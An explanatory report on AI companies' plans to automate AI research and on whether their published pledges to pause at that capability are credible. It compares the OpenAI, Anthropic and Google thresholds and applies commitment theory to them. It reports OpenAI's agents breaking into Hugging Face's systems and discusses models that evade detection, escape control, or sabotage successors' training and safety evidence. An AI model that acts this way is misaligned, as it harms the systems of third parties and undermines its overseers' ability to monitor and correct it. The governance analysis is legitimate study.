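# Plans to build automated AI researchers and promises to pause at that capability

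## The goal, the promise and what makes a promise credible

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. The leading AI companies pursue it openly, and several have also published safety rules that require stronger safeguards or a halt as they progress toward it. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has stated both positions unusually explicitly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its staff use AI, OpenAI repeated its goal of creating an automated AI researcher, a system that carries out AI research projects largely by itself, by March 2028. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to halt development of a model capable of fully automated AI research until it has specified adequate safeguards.

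The rule allows OpenAI to build its automated researcher if it works out the safeguards in time. If the capability arrives first, the company would have to stop, on its own judgement, at roughly the thing it had spent years trying to build, while its competitors might well carry on. Whether a firm can credibly promise to do that depends on what exactly it would stop, who could tell whether it had kept the promise, and what it would lose by going on.

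### How companies build a frontier model, and where AI agents help

A frontier model is at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Its training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous dataset. After each error, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes this as the longest and most expensive stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Because the model often runs code and uses tools during this stage, developers try to confine it to sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems.

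Evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves, takes place both during and after training. Release to customers comes last, but a company's own staff usually start using a model earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, staff messages and the company's code during internal deployment. This stage matters a great deal for AI research automation because a model can help build its successor before any customer has seen it.

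AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, already do part of this work. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by type of task, from deciding what to study through design, coding, running experiments and analysis to reporting the results. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the dominant use in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs then grew noticeably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, though running time is a poor measure of progress. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. All these figures come from OpenAI, which calls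 them preliminary.

If agents took over the remaining steps, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. A better model does research faster, and faster research produces the next model sooner. People both hope for and fear recursive self-improvement because of this loop. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced intelligence cheaper, and argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In its framework, OpenAI described the fear that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight could identify them, to the point where people lose control of the system. By September 2026 the company conceded that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

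Some observers doubt that the loop will run quickly. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, warned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement might come soon, and said that Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who took this as a sign of a helpful tool and saw no "great leap" in it. There is good reason for caution, because once agents take over the easy steps, the steps they cannot do set the pace, and experiments need computing power that better code cannot fully replace. OpenAI's halt rule matters if the capability is within reach, as OpenAI assumes, but it may not come into play for a long time if the doubters are right.

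### Frameworks, thresholds and pledges

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach, and Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they tend to share certain parts, including conditions for halting development, some form of internal and external oversight, and a procedure for changing the policy.

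A threshold is a capability level at which a framework requires a response. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. The halt rule belongs to the Critical level, and it covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks as well as AI research. OpenAI first put a model at that level in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

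A pause pledge is a company's statement that it will stop or delay developing a model under stated conditions. It may be a clause in a framework or a sentence in a chief executive's essay, and one may be much more binding than the other.

### Four things a company can pause

The word "pause" covers at least four different acts, and companies performed versions of all four in 2026.

A company can stop training. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects inside the company continued.

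A developer can stop or restrict its own use of a model that already exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the workloads individually.

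A company can withhold a model from release. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with Mythos, which it judged too good at finding weaknesses in software to offer to the public.

A pause can also stop one line of research while the rest continues. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its staff may use the model for security and safety research, but not for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents such measures as experiments and does not permanently commit to them.

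For AI research automation, these acts have different effects. Withholding release protects the public from misuse, but the model can keep working on its successor inside the company. If a company stops a training run, its existing models can still design the next one. The 14-day wait directly targets this loop of models building their successors, but it depends on a distinction between capability research and safety research that Anthropic draws itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, raises this objection.

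A narrow pause can also leave the total amount of research almost unchanged. When OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra in August 2026, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent within a week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and OpenAI calculated that this offset about 85 percent of the decline.

It is unclear which of these acts OpenAI's own rule requires. The phrase "halt further development" plainly covers further training of the model in question. But OpenAI elsewhere lists "internal use" and "further development" separately, so on a literal reading the company might stop training a Critical model and still use it, under safeguards, for research on other models.

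### What makes a promise to stop believable

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Others have little reason to rely on a promise if the person who makes it will be free to break it and will gain by doing so. The promise becomes believable when that person gives up some of that freedom or arranges to lose something by breaking it. One of Schelling's examples is the right to be sued, which textbooks list among a corporation's legal privileges. Nobody would lend money to a firm that no court could hold to its word, so the firm can make promises only because it can be sued. Schelling also pointed out that an agreement is unenforceable if no outside authority can punish a breach or if nobody can detect one.

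By this reasoning, a pause pledge must meet four requirements. One is a trigger clear enough that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it has been met. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's trigger fails this test because the company never defined several of the terms in it.

A promise to pause is credible only if somebody other than the promiser can see whether the condition for pausing has been met and whether the work has stopped. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations on safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, source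 code and training data. However, the tasks ITPro lists concern the models' alignment and OpenAI's monitoring, and do not include judging whether a model can automate AI research.

The pledge also has to state a response, including what work stops and what would allow it to resume. OpenAI's rule allows work to resume once the company has specified adequate safeguards, but the company itself decides when it has done so.

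Finally, breaking the promise must do whoever made it more harm than good. Anthropic's postponed training run illustrates this. Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or would see when training began. The blogger nevertheless believed that the company had postponed something, because Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

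A simple inequality puts the last requirement into numbers. Suppose that the trigger has fired and the firm is deciding whether to keep its word. Let G be what it gains by continuing, compared with the next best use of its staff and computers. Let H be the harm to itself that it avoids by stopping, such as an accident with its own model. Let L be the penalty if others detect the breach, whether in fines, lost customers or departing staff, and let p be the chance that they do detect it. A firm that continues can expect G − H − p × L. A firm that stops gets zero. It therefore stops when

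p × L + H > G.

Take G = 100, H = 20 and L = 300, in any unit of money. Self-interest covers 20 of the 100, so the expected penalty has to cover the other 80. The firm therefore stops only if p exceeds 80/300, or about 0.27. If the penalty were 600, a detection chance of about 0.13 would be enough. If it were below 80, the firm would continue even if it were certain to be caught. When self-interest is not enough, a pledge needs both a substantial penalty and a way for outsiders to discover a breach.

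The two terms on the left correspond to two reasons for stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. H is already large for a developer that is willing to do so, and p × L is large for one that is required to.

The model counts only the harm that falls on the firm, so a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm to the public and 20 to the company enters the calculation as 20. Leaders who care about the public will act as though H were larger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Such a promise needs no penalty if it is sincere, but it depends on a private belief that no outsider can check. The model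 also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although its executives, directors, investors and researchers may each put very different values on G and H.

Rivals also affect the calculation. If a competitor is about to build the same system, stopping may prevent less of the harm, and continuing may be worth more because a company that stops would fall behind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes this complaint about the company's pause in September 2026, saying that OpenAI paused "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. The model also assumes that the promise is fixed. If a company rewrites its rules before it reaches the threshold, there is no breach to detect, although its reputation may still suffer.

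Timing may be the most serious omission. A firm makes its pledge years ahead, when the gain from the forbidden capability is distant and uncertain, but has to keep it when the capability is within reach. In AI research automation, the capability that triggers the pause is close to the product the firm most wants, so G is likely to be near its highest when the firm has to pause. With the same H and L as before, a pledge that would hold at a gain of 100 fails once the gain reaches 320, even if every breach is discovered.

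## What the companies say they are building

### OpenAI's two dates

OpenAI announced its goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI loosely means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025), he said OpenAI would aim instead to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and would itself define what that meant.

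OpenAI's first, easier goal was an automated research intern by September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the intern would make human researchers much faster, while the 2028 system would run its own research projects. He also clarified that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

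Altman had described both the intern and the researcher as internal goals, though TechRadar expected the intern to reach the public as a more capable ChatGPT. The intern was to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run models. OpenAI's computing plans totaled $1.4 trillion, which presumably had to cover its products as well. Altman said that the company might "totally fail" to build the researcher, and that he was making the goal public because its effects could be so large.

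The dates therefore don't commit OpenAI to anything, but they show where its management was heading. The Information called an AI that improves itself through research a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. By March 2026 it had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), an MIT Technology Review interview with Pachocki. Pachocki pictured "a whole research lab in a data center".

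### The claim of September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, including some jobs that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements but did not name a test that the system had to pass.

Most of the figures OpenAI published with the claim measure inputs to its research. The 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday equal about 25 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour day a person works. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. The median researcher's use of agents, which had passed $600 a day by mid-August, is also an input. OpenAI valued that use at the prices it charges outside customers, which may be well above its own costs. An agent that spends eight hours on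 a hopeless approach still adds a full workday to the agents' total, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described the 3.1 days as "research output".

The rate of human intervention is a better guide to what the agents can do, although it does not measure research output either. People stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so most of those successes were joint work. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This count is closer to a measure of research output, but the company's computing power had also grown, and an experiment may find nothing.

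OpenAI published an update on 18 November that sorted its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Among the inputs, median use reached $2,400 a day in October, or roughly $600,000 over a working year at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each consumed at least $23,000 a day. A Russian report on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agent time had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. As a measure of output, it reports that OpenAI's frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests. Epoch AI, which created the index, put the industry's pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's pace was therefore only about 17 percent above Epoch's estimate, while its agent time rose elevenfold.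 However, the two estimates of pace cover different models and periods, and today's research may take months to show up in a finished model.

The update also lets readers check the intern claim against OpenAI's own task data. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours. In October, then, agents failed at or needed help with about two thirds of the tasks in the longer group. The claim concerned even longer tasks, of a few days. It can still be true, because an intern works under direction and OpenAI never said how often the system had to succeed, but these allowances make it a weak claim.

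In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam applied a stricter standard to the same data, estimating how long a task agents can complete 80 percent of the time. He put the length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Claude Mythos Preview managed about four hours at the same success rate on METR's benchmark of software tasks. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while real research is messy.

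His standard may be too strict for agents, since a researcher can run several at once and correct their work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. People also give agents harder work as they improve, which holds the success rate down. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how close a company is to an automated researcher.

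### Why the companies began with code

Code suits AI agents because a computer can check it. In reinforcement learning, running a program against tests is an easy way to grade it. A research idea can't be checked this way, and it may take weeks of experiments to find out whether it was any good.

Much of AI research also consists of writing code. A researcher with a new idea has to write an evaluation to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, and then add it to the main training run. An agent that does this well is useful to a laboratory even if it never produces a new research idea. It is also useful to every other business that writes software, so its developer can sell it years before building an automated researcher. OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex. Most of the company's technical staff were using it by March 2026, and the MIT Technology Review interview presented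 it as an early version of the AI researcher.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, helped improve the software that delivers OpenAI's models to customers and cut the cost of delivery by 20 percent, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. OpenAI can put the computing power it saves into research.

However, improving one component can have only a small effect on the whole. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, sped up a matrix multiplication routine used in training the company's Gemini models by 23 percent. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that this shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent. The routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that.

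Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Merged code is code that developers have accepted into a shared codebase, so the figure excludes discarded drafts. It does not measure how much human work went into the merged code, which can be a great deal, judging by Google's numbers.

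AI writes more than 75 percent of production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But staff fully handed only 11.9 percent of code changes to an agent in September, up from 7.5 percent in April, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), which draws on the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The other 88 percent needed human editing, and a person reviewed every change before release. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* (2026) instead describes the 11.9 percent as changes with very little human intervention.

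Code is also no longer the work that agents do best. In OpenAI's November data, they succeeded without help in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write code for running and serving models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. These rates depend on how hard the tasks in each group are, but they suggest that agents have spread from code into easier surrounding work, while much difficult engineering remains.

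A company that uses one tool for both business and research would lose more by pausing. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its members. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are rough, but they suggest that barring researchers from using such agents would slow their work considerably, even if the company kept selling the agents to customers.

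### Google and Anthropic, without a date

Google's leaders now talk about self-improvement as openly as OpenAI's. In October 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models already helping to make their successors. The Argon safety report, published around the same time, was much more cautious. It found no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole, based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. Google's internal index of Gemini's progress had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed Argon's unusually good results to more investment and computing power.

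A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) lists Argon among the releases that had restored Google's standing. Google's own report had explained Argon differently, and that report deserves more weight than an interview about how well the company was competing. Research may have sped up between October and late November, but the pace of Google's releases doesn't show that it did, because the company was also planning to spend around $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure.

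Kavukcuoglu said that agents now control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run their own experiments. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that Google wants this part to grow. In some areas of research, models test hypotheses by building and training small models and evaluating the results. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) points out that Google has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control. DeepMind's researchers have also presented Dream-RSI, a method in which agents build simulators from records of their past searches and use them to try thousands of search strategies without repeating each expensive experiment.

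Google's statements do not include a deadline like OpenAI's. Kavukcuoglu called AGI DeepMind's guiding ambition and said full self-improvement was still far away.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish did not give a target date either when he described the company's position on 5 November. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, which responded to METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that progress could accelerate further by default. Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads but does not set a date for automating that research.

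Companies that have not given a date may expect to reach this capability just as soon as those that have. In October, specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to twelve months, well before OpenAI's date of March 2028. These were forecasts by employees, who may be too close to the work to judge it well, but they suggest that OpenAI's date is not especially bold by the standards of the people building these systems.

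### The decisions left to people

According to OpenAI's September account, people at the company choose priorities, judge results and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". The November interviews support much of this. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Pretraining specialists had worked out some solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another still trusted his judgment about which ideas deserved attention, but doubted he would keep this advantage for long.

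In Google's safety report, people choose research directions, design experiments and diagnose training problems. Kavukcuoglu has said that human oversight will remain because of the danger of losing control. However, Faisal reports that DeepMind's agents already decide which experiments to run with the computing power they control. If a person sets the direction while agents make more and more of the choices within it, it would be hard to say when the person had stopped directing the research.

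METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's warning of "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Most of these accounts describe how the companies work now, and few commit a company to leaving any particular decision to humans.

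OpenAI says that its automated researcher should work under human supervision. It also says that the benefits of automated research do not mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI), and in November it added that its reporting did not indicate "an intention to pursue full RSI". The distinction is a fine one, because the company wants the researcher to advance deep learning, the technique behind its own models, through repeated improvements. In September, OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to reach full RSI safely, explaining that safety research might not keep pace and that more capable systems could become harder to monitor. It promised to respond to any unacceptable risk, if necessary by slowing or stopping development, and reported "strong progress" toward its March 2028 goal.

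## The thresholds for AI research automation

A promise to stop if a risk becomes unacceptable does not define what counts as unacceptable. OpenAI defined this for AI research automation, which it calls AI self-improvement, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI previously treated self-improvement as one aspect of a model's autonomy. It made self-improvement a separate category in 2025 because a rapid acceleration inside a company could be hard to track and could cause irreversible harm.

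A model reaches the High level when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The fixed year matters because researchers get used to their tools, and a long series of small improvements might never reach the threshold if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it. The definition is based on how much a model helps researchers and doesn't require research to move at a particular speed, so a shortage of computing power may still slow research at a company whose model meets it.

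OpenAI requires fairly little when a model reaches High self-improvement capability. Besides the general requirement for safeguards before release, the only specific measure it lists is security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the model. For High cyberattack capability, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external release and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly as a warning. By that point, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level. Meanwhile, it can keep training the model and using it for research.

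The Critical level is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it can cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024. In the second case, the model must be able to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

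OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one. If each generation of model took four weeks, a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would have built about three new generations by then, or six if it waited six months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the test is met. That figure assumes roughly seven months at five times the 2024 pace; three months at that pace would give 15 months' worth. OpenAI could act sooner, since its wording refers to what a model is capable of, and it also calls for extreme caution with models that it forecasts will become Critical. But forecasts are easier to dispute than measured progress, particularly inside a company that wants to continue.

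The agent test is supposed to detect the capability earlier, but OpenAI does not specify which research tasks the agent must perform, or whether it must outperform an average researcher or the best one. The choice of tasks matters because an agent might design better experiments than anyone at the company and still need an engineer to keep the training run going.

Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has written the standard, but it must then meet that standard during development, even if it never plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, points out that the 2025 framework doesn't contain such a standard. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards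 are for the High level.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but when it classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks in September 2026, it still linked to the 2025 revision. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it needed a broader approach and promised to develop the framework further. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or deployment. These reviews can catch a dangerous model below the Critical level, but they do not define what counts as automated AI research.

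OpenAI sets out a second set of levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with AI laws in California and the European Union. The framework treats self-improvement as part of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At the second of the framework's three tiers, a model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. At the top tier, it outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide its behaviour so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

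The regulatory document's tiers combine competence with the ability to deceive, and they do not measure the pace of research. A model that automated all of OpenAI's research but was easy to monitor could therefore be Critical under the Preparedness Framework without reaching the regulatory document's top tier. The regulatory document also sets out a different response. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it may approve continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable.

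### Anthropic's changing definition

Anthropic has revised its threshold more often than OpenAI has. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, split AI research automation into two levels (Anthropic, 2026). A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It reached the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

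AI R&D-4 was the point at which AI could replace only junior researchers. At that threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them. Anthropic dropped this structure in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026, two weeks after judging that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4.

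Version 3.0 described an acceleration that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. If agents let every researcher do twice as much work, but the company had no additional computers for their experiments, capabilities might improve only 30 percent faster. The company would then meet the threshold if it measured productivity, but fall well short if it measured capabilities. Version 3.1, in April, chose progress in capabilities, which is the harder threshold to meet if computing power is what limits research.

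Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, words the threshold more precisely. It covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Examples include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. As at OpenAI, meeting either of two tests is enough to reach the threshold.

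One test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what the staff costs. A model that automated 95 percent of the work but depended on people for the rest would not meet this test.

The other test is a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate it would otherwise have predicted, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that research automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

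Anthropic illustrates the doubled rate of progress with a developer that, in a normal year, triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. These gains multiply to a ninefold effective scale-up. At twice the normal rate, the developer would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up. Doubling the number of researchers, or how much each of them does, would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

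Anthropic's planned response includes ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, records of all critical development work with AI searching them for problems, and systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour. The company also plans to improve its internal attacks on its safeguards until they find more weaknesses than its public bug bounty programmes do. It would publish a Risk Report on this work, and at least one disinterested outside expert would review the report. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026.

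The other part recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. A developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state or a malicious insider, including its own chief executive, could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It should also argue that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence here because AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the safety argument, and could have manipulated it.

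Anthropic's own plan does not include a halt. The company dropped its earlier commitment to pause, and although it may still stop if it thinks that appropriate, crossing the research threshold does not automatically require it to. OpenAI, by contrast, begins its response to Critical with a halt but says much less about the safeguards that would follow.

A separate Anthropic threshold may matter sooner. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge to plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to catastrophe later. Anthropic expects this to arise first inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. In response, Anthropic describes its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring,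 and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. A model could cross this threshold without accelerating research, by doing a great deal of routine work with poor supervision. Version 3.4 has no direct replacement for the entry-level research threshold, although Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier levels with less demanding responses may be sensible.

### Google, and companies without a research threshold

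The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends stronger protection against model theft at the automation level. It also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models at either level.

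The word "any" makes Google's automation level about as broad as Anthropic's replacement test. The acceleration level is looser, because "substantially" can cover a wide range of speeds. A model also reaches that level only after Google has used it and progress has accelerated.

Other developers' frameworks were less specific about AI research automation. Meta's framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for automated research. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, but also had no threshold for automated research. METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025, none of them Chinese. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, included uncontrolled autonomous AI research among the dangers it tested for that year. Companies often revise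 these documents, so their positions may have changed since, but several major developers entered 2026 without a published threshold for this capability.

### Why the same speed can fall on different sides

The table compares the three companies' definitions. OpenAI's are those of April 2025, Anthropic's those of July 2026 and Google's those of September 2025.

| Company and test | Unit measured | Baseline | Level | Required or planned response | Who decides |
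|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Equal to a capable mid-career research engineer | Security controls | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Critical: agent | Research ability | Human researchers, not further defined | Superhuman | Halt until adequate safeguards are specified; safeguards during development | As above |
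| OpenAI, Critical: speed | Calendar time per model generation | Equivalent progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time, for several months | As for the agent test | As above |
| Anthropic: replacement | Ability to do research staff's work | All its research scientists and engineers | Full replacement, at a cost within a factor of five | Security research, logging, behaviour and safeguard tests, externally reviewed Risk Report | Anthropic |
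| Anthropic: acceleration | Rate of progress in overall capabilities | Expected rate, and fastest extended rate without significant AI help | Twice both, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | As for replacement | Anthropic |
| Google: acceleration | Rate of AI progress | Historical rates | Substantially faster | Security controls and safety case review | Google |
| Google: automation | Ability to do a research team's work | Any Google team focused on improving AI | Full automation at comparable cost | Stronger security and safety case review | Google |

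A company that progresses three times as fast as in 2024, entirely because of AI agents, would cross Anthropic's threshold if 2024 is also the right baseline for Anthropic's rule. It would not meet OpenAI's speed test, which requires model generations to take four weeks. At three times the 2024 speed, they would take almost seven weeks, down from 20.

Capability gains compound, so a fivefold speed-up leads to much larger gains than a doubling. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold effective scale-up each year. Six months at twice that pace would bring a ninefold gain, compared with a 243-fold gain at five times the pace. OpenAI's speed test can therefore allow far more change before it requires a response, although its agent test might require one earlier.

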